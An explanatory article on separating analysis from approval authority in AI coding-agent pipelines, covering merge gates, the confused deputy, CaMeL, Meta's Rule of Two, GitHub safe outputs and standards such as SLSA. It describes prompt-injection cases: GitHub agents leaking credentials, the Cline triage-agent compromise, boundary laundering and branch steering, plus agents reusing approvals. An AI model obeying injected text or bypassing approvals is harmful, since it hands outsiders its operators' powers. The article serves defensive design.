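# Separating authority from analysis in AI agent pipelines, and who may approve changes

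## Proposing, approving and merging changes

Software teams keep a program's source code in a repository, a shared store that records every version of every file. Before a change to the code reaches users, one party usually writes it, another checks it, another accepts it into the repository, and a last step installs the new version. AI agents, which are programs in which a large language model reads files, runs commands and calls other software, can now do any of these steps. A team can also chain several agents into a pipeline, where each works on the previous one's output.

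In an AI agent pipeline, analysis means reading, diagnosing, reviewing and recommending, without changing the program. Authority is the power to make a change take effect by approving, merging or deploying it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines authority a little more broadly, as the power to operate on protected resources or make binding decisions about them. Separation of duties is the rule that no single party may both propose a sensitive action and authorise it. The rule is far older than software, and much of the difficulty in applying it to AI agents is deciding what counts as a separate party.

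### One bug fix, from report to release

In an invented example, an online shop's checkout page fails when someone types a space in the postcode. A customer reports the fault on the shop's public issue tracker, and that report starts a pipeline of six parties.

A triage agent reads the source code and incoming reports from anyone. It confirms that the fault is real, identifies the file that probably causes it, and adds a label and a comment to the report. A credential is a token, key or login that lets its holder act under an identity. The triage agent's credential is a token that lets it read code and label and comment on reports, but write nothing else.

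A fixing agent reads the report, the triage comment and the code around the fault. Its token lets it write only to its own branches, which are separate lines of development in the repository. It cannot write to main, the branch the shop uses to build its live site. The agent corrects two lines, adds a test and saves the result as a commit, a recorded set of edits. It then becomes the author of the change by opening a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared repository.

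Next, a review agent reads the pull request, the surrounding code and the test results. Its token lets it comment on pull requests but not make edits. It notices that the fix overlooks tab characters. The fixing agent adds a second commit, and the review agent comments that the change looks ready to merge.

The approver reads the same material, plus the review agent's comments. Unlike the agents before it, the approver can write an approval that counts toward the merge gate, which is the set of conditions a repository enforces before a pull request may merge, such as approvals and passing tests. Branch protection is the group of repository settings that enforces the gate on named branches. On the shop's main branch, the settings require passing tests and one approval from an identity on a short list, other than the author. The approver's credential belongs to an identity on that list. The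 repository treats that identity the same way whether a person, an AI agent or a fixed program acts under it.

The merge service is an ordinary program with no language model. It reads the state of the gate and writes the change to main once every condition holds. It has the only credential that can write to main. A deployment step then reads main, builds the site and installs it on the live servers. This step has a credential for those servers but none for editing source code.

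A pull request can change after someone has approved it, so an approval should name the exact version it covers. If the fixing agent pushes a third commit after the approval, that commit becomes the head revision, meaning the latest commit in the pull request. If the gate still counts the earlier approval, code that the approver never read reaches main. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, found the same fault in a gate that allows or blocks agents' commands. The first implementation tied each approval to a description of the action, so a file that changed after the approval still ran. Jing fixed this by recording a digest of the file, a short fingerprint computed from its bytes, and computing it again just before execution. A later version still allowed some approvals to be reused, blocking only 77.8% of attempts. It blocked 100% once Jing made every approval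 valid for a single use.

A role's name does not guarantee any of this. For a triage agent to be read-only, its tools and its token must be read-only, whatever its owners call it. Chen and colleagues examined 13 configurations of three coding agents against a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials. The Plan configuration of OpenCode, one of the three, bars its main agent from ordinary file editing but leaves it access to the command line. It reached the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted configuration. The Plan mode of Google's Gemini CLI, which also removes the command line, reached only 76.

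### Recommendation and approval

The review agent and the approver may both write that the fix is correct and ready, in the same words, but only the approver's statement is an approval. The review agent's is a recommendation, which the gate ignores and the approver is free to ignore. A simple test of the difference is to remove each party from the pipeline in turn, since the fix can still reach main without the review agent but not without the approver.

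Chen and colleagues turn roughly this test into a definition. A group of parties is a minimal sufficient coalition for an outcome if its members can bring it about together, but could not if any one of them left. In their example, a bank may owe a client compensation. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition exists. If the handler can pay directly, the handler alone is a coalition. If the handler can only request a payment, and a payment reviewer can only approve one, the smallest coalition has two members. For the shop's fix, the coalition is the fixing agent and the approver, leaving aside the merge service, which applies the gate mechanically.

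Under this definition, adding an agent does not necessarily separate authority, which is easy to miss on a diagram. Suppose the shop adds another agent beside the approver. If the gate requires that agent's approval as well, the coalition grows to three. If the new agent only receives its own copy of the approver's powers, a change needs no more consent than before, and an attacker has one more agent to compromise. Chen and colleagues call this second case authority replication, as opposed to authority separation.

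Their measurements of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, show that a single setting can greatly change what the assistant can do alone. In the two modes that use approvals, Codex could reach 597 of the 599 outcomes, and 279 of those needed both the assistant and a reviewer. In Full Access mode, it could reach all 599, and the assistant could bring about every one of them alone.

Coalitions do not reflect influence. If an approver accepts every recommendation without reading the change, the approver still formally holds the authority, but the review agent in effect decides.

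### Prompt injection

The bug report at the start of the pipeline is text from a stranger. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, and it can mistake one for the other. Text in the material that the model treats as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

How much an attacker gains this way depends on the credentials of the agent that reads the text. A misled triage agent can write a misleading comment, which may then mislead the fixing agent. But a misled fixing agent can only open a bad pull request, which still has to pass the gate. A misled approver can let the change in. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its legitimate powers on the outsider's behalf.

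Jing deliberately uses a severe threat model, in which the adversary is the agent itself or an attacker who has subverted it through prompt injection and controls everything it emits. Jing also points out that an action can be dangerous even when every input was trustworthy. An agent with a legitimate goal may still try to delete a protected file or reuse an old approval. Requiring a second party's consent therefore gives some protection against plain error, even in a pipeline that no outsider can write to.

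### Where the rule comes from

Dividing duties was common in bookkeeping long before it became a principle of computing. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* brought the idea into computer security as "separation of privilege", one of eight design principles for machines that many people share. The principle is that a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, an observation the paper credits to Roger Needham in 1973. Different programs, organisations or people can hold the two keys, so "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's examples are a bank safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

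Under least privilege, another of the eight principles, every program and user should work with only the powers the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to audit after a misuse. The shop applies least privilege through narrow tokens, and separation of privilege through the approval required at the gate. Neither protects much without the other, since a fixing agent whose token can write to main can bypass the approver. Saltzer and Schroeder thought of the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

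The military version is the two-person rule. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires that nobody acting alone be able to perform an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure on a nuclear weapon. Units designate "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task, and they report a violation as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering occurred. Each member of the pair must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly, and two people with only interim certification may not pair up. By that standard, an approver who could not recognise a bad change would not count as a second person, though a merge gate would accept the approval.

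In a no-lone zone, two people watch over the same task, whereas commercial practice gives them different steps of it. A 1987 paper by David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney introduced this second approach to computer security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, several professional and government bodies sponsored a meeting that October in response to the paper.

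Clark and Wilson's model is meant to protect the integrity of business records, meaning that the figures in the system match the goods and money in the world. As Simon and Zurko (1997) describe it in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, users may change important data only by running designated programs, and whoever certifies such a program may not run it. Each business process is divided into steps, with a different person for each. To discourage collusion, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing those people at random, so that would-be conspirators end up together only by chance. The model was hard to maintain because a security administrator had to update the list of who might do what by hand and remember who had certified each program, which the model did not record.

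Simon and Zurko use purchase orders to explain why duties are separated. One person who both creates and approves orders can invent a phony order and pocket the money, whereas two people would have to conspire, at a much higher risk of discovery. The fear of being caught has no obvious counterpart in a software agent, but separation still means that two parties have to go wrong instead of one, provided that the same cause does not mislead both.

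### Static and dynamic separation

Separation is static when one party can never hold both roles. In Simon and Zurko's example, nobody who may create orders may ever approve one. The shop would have static separation if it permanently kept the fixing agent's identity off the list of approvers. Static separation is easy to enforce because it requires only control over group membership and no record of who did what. But Simon and Zurko consider it unrealistic for human organisations, where people often have good reasons to act in both roles.

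Under dynamic separation, a party may hold both roles, but not for the same change. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) gives the standard example. A clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it, and a clerk issues the cheque. Any clerk may prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but not both for the same voucher. A supervisor may prepare a voucher when a clerk is absent, but may not then approve it. In the shop, two coding agents could each write fixes and approve the other's, but the gate would reject an agent's approval of its own fix.

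Dynamic separation requires a record of who performed each earlier step. Sandhu stored this record in each voucher, as a paper form carries its signatures. The record begins as a list of steps and permitted roles, and a name replaces each role as the work proceeds. Once Tom has prepared the voucher and Dick has approved it, the system rejects any attempt by Tom to issue the cheque. The account that the money comes from lasts much longer than any voucher and could not store such a history in full, so Sandhu allowed it to change only as a side effect of steps taken on a voucher. A repository with branch protection works in much the same way. The pull request is short-lived and records who wrote, reviewed and approved the change, and the main branch changes only when a pull request merges.

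Clark and Wilson believed that dynamic separation was very hard to achieve and should be at most an optional feature. Sandhu disagreed, and today's merge gates support his view in simple cases because they can compare an approver's identity with the author's. The exact wording of the rule still matters. Simon and Zurko list several dynamic variants, the simplest of which only forbids a user from acting in both roles at the same time. Under that rule, an agent could propose a change, drop the author's role, take up the approver's and approve its own change. A stricter variant forbids users from acting on anything they have already acted on. This prevents self-approval, but read literally it would also stop the fixing agent from adding its second commit. The most flexible variant uses the full history and forbids any one user from completing every step of a task on the same object.

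Even when programs make the decisions, Sandhu wanted separate programs to prepare, approve and issue, and no one programmer to be able to modify all three. Others had argued that splitting the steps then served no purpose, and that a single program could do all three as long as its programmer did not also operate it. In an agent pipeline, Sandhu's rule also covers the instructions and settings of the fixing agent and the approver, since anyone who can rewrite both controls both the proposed change and its approval.

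### Three views on who should approve

The approver in the shop's pipeline could be a person, another AI agent or a fixed program. One view is that a person must approve each change, as the user does in the Codex mode that asks for approval before the assistant takes certain actions. Another is that a separate AI agent may approve routine changes, much as a second Codex mode replaces the user with a reviewer built on a language model. A third is that the decision should follow fixed rules outside any model, as in Jing's policy gate, which gives the same verdict on the same action whichever model proposed it.

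## Why an agent that reads outside material should not hold the power to act

Supporters of all three views accept that an agent that reads text from outsiders should not be able to apply changes on its own. An analysing agent has to read such text, because its job is to analyse bug reports, pull requests and web pages. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, which could let an outsider use whatever authority the agent holds.

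The argument rests on how hard it is to make a model immune to such text. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey instructions in one part of its input but not in another. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority, or filter and label outside text before the model reads it. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that such defences generally rely on learned behaviour, so they give no hard guarantee. They may stop most attacks, but an attacker can try as often as they like through a public issue tracker. For much the same reason, Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failure.

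Checking credentials does not solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its holder is permitted to take. If an agent with merge rights merges a change, the repository receives the same valid token whether the idea for the change came from the owner or from a sentence in a bug report.

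### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a much older program with a similar weakness. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave its compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write to the directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

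In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission, and no way to specify which one it was using for a particular write. He found no faulty line of code to blame, because the code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Checking the file name would not have helped, because users had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one.

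His solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An agent that can merge changes is in much the same position as the compiler. It works on a stranger's text with its operator's credential, and the repository checks only whether the credential permits the action. Hardy could match each of the compiler's steps to the right capability because its code determined what it did with a file name. This is harder for an agent because a language model chooses its next step partly based on what it reads, so an outsider can influence which step it takes and which of its powers it uses.

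Capabilities still limit the damage that injected text can do. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon in which every operation on files, networks or repositories requires a token that the agent received at the start. Injected text can therefore change the model's requests without expanding its permissions. The researchers formally prove that an agent receives no token beyond its grant, but they rely on the build process rather than a proof to prevent forgery. A misled agent could still misuse the tokens it holds, so L3M also separates duties for both approvals and data. No process that can read private data may send it out.

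### Two cases from 2026

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University disclosed that outsiders could hijack three AI agents that work on GitHub: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent (SecurityWeek, *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*). All three read text in pull requests or issues, and the researchers got each to reveal credentials. Two started automatically when the text arrived, while Copilot started only after a person assigned it the issue.

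Claude Code Security Review only needed to analyze code, but it could also run commands in an environment that held secrets. All three agents shared this arrangement, and Guan blames it more than any particular bug. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity at 9.4, in the critical range, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. Anthropic's fix removed one tool but did not restrict the agent to the tools a review needs. Google added protective wording to its agent's instructions and left the tools unchanged. Guan told SecurityWeek that the underlying problem remained in both agents, though he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix. GitHub classified the problem in its agent as a known architectural limitation.

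A narrow token would have helped, but it is not enough if the agent can reach a more powerful job by another route. In December 2025 Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, introduced an agent to triage incoming reports. Its token was about as narrow as that of the shop's triage agent. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, explains that the agent could also run shell commands, and that its workflow shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the workflow that published nightly releases. An attacker who controlled the triage agent could therefore reach the release workflow and its publishing credentials. These credentials belonged to a channel for test versions, but the security researcher Adnan Khan found in *Clinejection* that they gave the same access as the production ones.

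Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. The company did not act until he made it public on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, but while replacing its credentials it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The version was available for about eight hours and installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their consent. Cline found no other meaningful change to the package. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft's security researchers saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the intruder got the token, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

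Cline's audit found no unauthorised commits in its source repository, but the merge gate could not have prevented the release because the publishing token was enough to deploy a new version without a pull request or an approval. This made whoever held the token a "coalition of one", in Chen and colleagues' terms. Cline has since removed the triage agent, stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and given up long-lived tokens for that channel.

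### Two models with different powers

Several designs separate the part of a system that reads outside text from the part that acts, and they differ mainly in what they let pass between the two. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed an early version with two language models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, but never receives outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and Willison assumes that it may "go rogue at any moment". An ordinary program called the controller passes work between them.

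Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a label, such as VAR1. The privileged model receives only the label, never the email's text, and requests a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and displays it to the user when the privileged model instructs it to.

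The quarantined model can pass the privileged model only labels and answers that an ordinary program can verify, such as a choice from a fixed list of categories. An attacker who controls the quarantined model cannot call a tool, but can write a summary that is false or that persuades the user to do something harmful. Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that leaks outside text to the privileged model undoes the protection.

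*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes this split as a separation of duty. It differs from the separation at a merge gate because the quarantined model has no veto, so the privileged model still acts without anyone else's approval.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

The dual-model pattern also left a gap, because hostile text could still change the data used in a plan. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but relies on the quarantined model to find the address. Hostile text in the notes could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant would then follow the correct plan but send the document to the attacker.

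Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL to fix it. In CaMeL, as Willison explains, the privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter then runs the program, calling tools and sending outside text to the quarantined model as the program requires. The interpreter also tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything derived from an untrusted value is untrusted too. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies. For example, if Bob's address came from an email and is not on a trusted list, a policy can make the interpreter ask the user before sending anything. The researchers call these tags capabilities, but the tags describe data and don't grant access to it as Hardy's capabilities do.

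In this design, only values, not instructions, cross the boundary. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable. That can still matter a great deal if the program uses the variable to decide what to do next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They left out the data policies, partly because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. The planning model wrote every possible branch in advance, so an attacker could not add a new action. But in an attack the researchers call branch steering, a deceptive element on the screen could make the quarantined model report something false, which sent the program down a branch that suited the attacker.

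A merge pipeline could have the same weakness. If its program merges any change the reviewer finds safe, and the reviewer is a model that has read hostile text, the attacker only needs to change the reviewer's answer from no to yes, without altering the program.

CaMeL's policies could forbid a merge that depends on such an answer, but someone has to write and maintain them. *The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a gap in the tracking. When a condition determines whether a variable changes, CaMeL updates the variable's tag only on the branch that runs. A variable can therefore keep a clean tag even though untrusted data determined that it would stay the same. The separation also makes agents less capable. Foerster and colleagues' version retained at most 57% of leading models' performance on a test of computer tasks.

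### From one agent to the next

CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a pipeline. They built a system of three agents, each running its own instance of CaMeL but without data policies. An orchestrator took the user's request, a second agent read a database, and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained hostile text.

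The orchestrator and the database agent both kept to their plans because their planning models never received that text. The orchestrator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. The messaging agent's planning model read the hostile text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They also argue that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

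In the shop's pipeline, the triage agent's comment could carry hostile text to the fixing agent in the same way. Although another of the shop's agents wrote the comment, the fixing agent should trust it no more than the customer's report it is based on.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Since CaMeL on each agent already stopped nearly all the attacks, few of them seem to have exploited the gap between agents, though an attacker who knew of the gap could target it. Multi-CaMeL also made the agents worse at their tasks, but only modestly with the strongest models.

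### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two is easier to apply because it does not require tracking every value. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

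If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that reads incoming email, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A hostile email could make it forward private messages to an attacker. To prevent this, a developer could remove one of the three properties: let the assistant read only email from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or require a person to check any message to an untrusted recipient.

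The rule also covers a danger that a ban on changing code would miss. The shop's triage agent reads strangers' reports and posts public comments. If the shop's source code is private, the agent has all three properties, and an outsider might get it to publish that code in a comment. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of labels would remove most of this risk, but it would also remove the agent's written explanations.

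The rule sets no boundary inside the agent, so an attacker who hijacks the agent can use both of its remaining properties. Meta acknowledges that an agent that cannot send anything out can still give its user false information. Handing work to a new session does not automatically help, because the new session may take in hostile text through notes from the session that processed it. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

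### Safe outputs

GitHub applies the separation to software development in Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents as automated jobs on a repository. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it should not, and will misuse the channels it is allowed to use.

The agent therefore runs in an isolated container with read-only access to the repository. Unlike the agents in the April findings, it holds no secrets. A separate proxy holds the key needed to reach the language model and forwards the agent's requests.

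The agent cannot open a pull request or post a comment itself, so it writes a structured request to a file, which GitHub calls a safe output. After the agent finishes, fixed filters check that the workflow's owner allows that type of request, limit the number of requests, and remove secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent, also without write permission, looks for leaked credentials and malicious code, and returns a pass or a fail. If the request passes, a separate job carries it out with only the permissions that type of request needs, according to GitHub's *Security Architecture*. The default limits in GitHub's *Safe Outputs* are one new pull request, one comment and three labels per run.

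The agent can send a request and its contents across the boundary without having the power to carry it out. A hijacked agent can still write the code, title and explanation of a pull request, as long as it stays within the limits and passes the checks. GitHub accepts this, saying that a compromised agent can affect its own stage and whatever it passes to the next one. GitHub also notes that even without secrets, such an agent could try to overwhelm maintainers with pointless pull requests, which is one reason for the limits.

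The protection also depends on how a team sets up the rest of the repository. GitHub recommends that a person review the resulting pull requests, but a team can instead grant direct write access, which safe outputs do not cover. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, these pull requests do not start the repository's automated tests by default. A merge gate that requires passing tests will therefore hold them until the team arranges for the tests to run.

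### What a hijacked reader can still do

In all of these designs, an outsider can still mislead the agent that reads outside material, even without a hidden instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes prompt injection from judgment manipulation, in which outside data sways an agent's decision without being mistaken for a command. An agent has to read data to make decisions, so the data can always influence them.

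In the shop's pipeline, a customer's report might falsely blame a security check for the fault at checkout. The fixing agent, following its instructions, could propose removing the check, and the review agent could read the same report and recommend the change. Both agents would be acting within their permissions, and the pull request would be of an allowed type. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on content relevant to its task. That might not help here, because the agent has to work out the cause of the fault, so the report's claim about the cause is relevant to its task.

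The bad proposal still needs approval, and the pull request gives the approver something definite to inspect and refuse. But stopping the attack now depends more on the approver, who may have to read text that the attacker has influenced. A plausible explanation can deceive a human approver. An AI approver is itself an agent that reads outside material and holds the power to act, the combination all of these designs are meant to avoid. Nothing in the text can persuade a fixed rule, but the rule checks only the conditions someone wrote in advance.

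## The view that a person must approve each change

Supporters of human approval would let agents write, test and review a change, but only a person could approve it. Patel (2026), an engineer at the technology company Broadcom, advises teams in *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production* to treat agents like junior engineers, who are quick and willing but short on judgement. "Advisor" agents could open pull requests but never apply changes. "Operator" agents could act within narrow limits, but any risky action would need a person's approval, and a log would record who gave it. Supporters of the strict form of this view would require a person's approval for every change, arguing that nobody can reliably tell in advance which changes are risky.

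### The case for a human approver

One argument is that a person can be held accountable for a decision, whereas an AI approver has no job or reputation to lose. If the postcode fix breaks the shop's checkout page, the shop can ask the person who approved it what they checked, and can retrain, discipline or dismiss them. People know this before they approve a change, which gives them a reason to be careful.

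A critic could reply that the shop can hold someone responsible without having a person approve each change. Its owners answer to customers for whatever their agents do, and the shop could make one engineer responsible for setting up an AI approver. But that engineer might never see the change, and so could not explain why it was accepted. If a person approves each change, someone is responsible for that particular decision. The argument for human approval still depends on the quality of the review, because someone who had no time to understand a change had no real control over it, and blaming them afterwards will not make the next change safer.

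People also know things that the repository does not contain. Patel writes that agents do not fully understand the business context or how much risk a company will accept. In the shop's case, the code and tests may show that deleting spaces from postcodes fixes the fault, but they may not show that the courier's system rejects a postcode without its space, or that the shop has promised its bank to leave the checkout page alone until January. Someone who spoke to the courier or the bank would know. The shop could write such facts down for its agents, which would narrow the gap, but only while somebody kept the documents up to date. Not everyone has this advantage over an agent. A contractor who joined last week may know less about the shop than an agent that has read all its documents.

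The security argument is that prompt injection does not work on a person as it does on a model. A person who reads "approve this change" in a customer's report knows that the customer wrote it, and will probably be suspicious. A single piece of hostile text is therefore less likely to mislead both the fixing agent and the approver when the approver is a person. An attacker can also try hundreds of wordings on an automated approver, but a person would soon notice the attempts.

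A hijacked agent can still persuade a human approver with a false but plausible explanation. Patel wants agents to store the reasoning behind each action for reviewers to read, and would treat unclear reasoning as a warning sign. That check would miss reasoning that is clear but false. Approval based only on the agent's account of a change loses much of the protection that a human approver was supposed to add.

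### How a code platform enforces the rule

GitHub's basic setting requires a certain number of approvals before a pull request can merge into a protected branch. Authors cannot approve their own pull requests, so even a single required approval must come from another identity.

A team can also control whose approval counts. A file named CODEOWNERS lists the people or teams responsible for particular files and folders, and branch protection can require an owner's approval for any change to them. In November 2025 GitHub added a separate rule that requires a set number of approvals from named teams for changes to certain paths. A company can apply this rule to one repository or to all of them. GitHub intends it to supplement CODEOWNERS, which can name individuals and request reviews without requiring them.

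GitHub's example requires two approvals from one team for any change to workflow files, which define a repository's automated jobs. In an agent pipeline, these files can determine which agents run, what they may do and which credentials they receive, so an agent that could change them without a person's approval might be able to remove approval requirements elsewhere.

Other settings tie the approval to what actually merges. A repository can dismiss existing approvals when someone adds a commit, so that the approver has to look again. GitHub later closed several less obvious gaps:

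- GitHub used to combine approvals from separate pull requests if they pointed to the same commit and the same target branch, so a pull request could merge without an approval of its own. An approval now counts only toward the pull request on which the reviewer gave it.
- Users could prepare the final merge on their own computers and slip in changes that nobody had reviewed. GitHub now rejects such a merge unless its contents match the version that GitHub generates.
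- The merge base, the most recent commit that the two branches have in common, could change after a review, so that the approver had compared the change with a different starting point. Where a repository dismisses outdated approvals, GitHub now dismisses them in this case too, though it usually keeps them if the move introduces nothing new.

A reviewer can also become a co-author of the change. Suppose the shop's approver is a person who notices a small mistake in the fixing agent's pull request, pushes a correction to the agent's branch and then approves the result. The approval counts because the approver did not open the pull request, even though nobody else has read the correction. A repository can be set to prevent this by requiring approval of the last push from someone other than the person who made it.

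All of these settings compare identities, so they enforce approval by a person only if the team keeps its agents off the list of approvers and stops agents from approving through people's accounts. Enforcement also depends on the administrators, who can change the settings.

### What the standards require

Security standards differ on whether the approver has to be a person. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) is a catalogue of safeguards from the U.S. standards institute. Its control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to document which duties of individuals it needs to separate and to set access permissions to match.

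AC-5 lets the organisation choose which duties to separate, so it does not specifically require a second party to approve code. It also leaves open whether that party must be human. The control refers to "individuals", but NIST's explanation mentions dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", and a program could hold a role. The next control in the catalogue, on least privilege, explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users. AC-5 does not mention such processes, which slightly favours reading it as a rule about people.

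An addition to another control, CM-5, is stricter. It requires dual authorisation for changes to the parts of a system that the organisation selects. According to *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, a copy of the NIST text, two qualified individuals must approve and implement each such change, and "individuals" most naturally means people. But the addition applies only where an organisation adopts it. Open Security Architecture, which also reproduces the catalogue, lists automated enforcement of change restrictions in NIST's standard set for high-impact systems, but does not list dual authorisation in any standard set. The catalogue dates from 2020, before today's coding agents, and the list of changes in NIST's August 2025 update includes neither AC-5 nor CM-5.

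SOC 2 is a type of report in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls against the *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 requires the company to authorise, document, test and approve changes, among other steps. The accompanying "points of focus" mention a process for approving changes before they take effect. Neither the criterion nor these points require the approver to be human or to be different from whoever made the change. Criterion CC6.3 lists segregation of duties as something to consider when granting access.

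The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022, and accounting firms describe the effect differently. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* refers to new control requirements and to ensuring that no one can approve or test their own work. AAFCPAs (2023), another firm, stresses that the points are considerations rather than criteria, and that the criteria have not changed since 2017. Even on Wolf & Company's reading, a separate AI agent might qualify as the approver. A company may still have to show its auditor that a person approves every pull request, but only if it chose that control and described it as its own.

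SLSA's *Source* comes closest to the view that a person must approve each change. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for showing how software was produced, and its source track has four levels. At Level 3, an organisation must enforce and document its own technical controls, but can choose who approves changes. At Level 4, at least two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 is recent, and SLSA (2025) was still adding it to a draft in April.

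The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers. When a person uploads a change, one other person's approval is enough. An agent does not count as a trusted person, so two people have to review any change it uploads under its own identity. The shop's merge gate requires only one approval, and would fall short of Level 4 even if a person gave that approval.

Level 4 also covers some of the gaps that GitHub's settings address. People must review the final version, including anything added during the review, and an approval for one branch does not apply to another. The platform must clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do, so an agent's summary would not be enough. If an organisation switches a control off for a while, it cannot claim continuous enforcement, and the record starts again from a new version.

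SLSA allows one large exception, under which an organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, for example by letting it merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are bots that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside software a project uses. A trusted robot must act only in explicitly defined contexts, and its identity and code must not be open to unilateral influence. An agent that reads public bug reports fits the purpose of this definition poorly, because a stranger who cannot change its code may still influence what it does. But the definition restricts influence only over identity and code, so an organisation could argue that its agent qualifies.

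### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 several news outlets reported that Amazon was restoring human sign-off for changes made with the help of AI. Amazon denies it.

The reports followed four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. One of them stopped shoppers from checking out for about six hours, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked engineers to attend a weekly meeting that is normally optional. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that his briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times's *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reported from the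 note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted changes.

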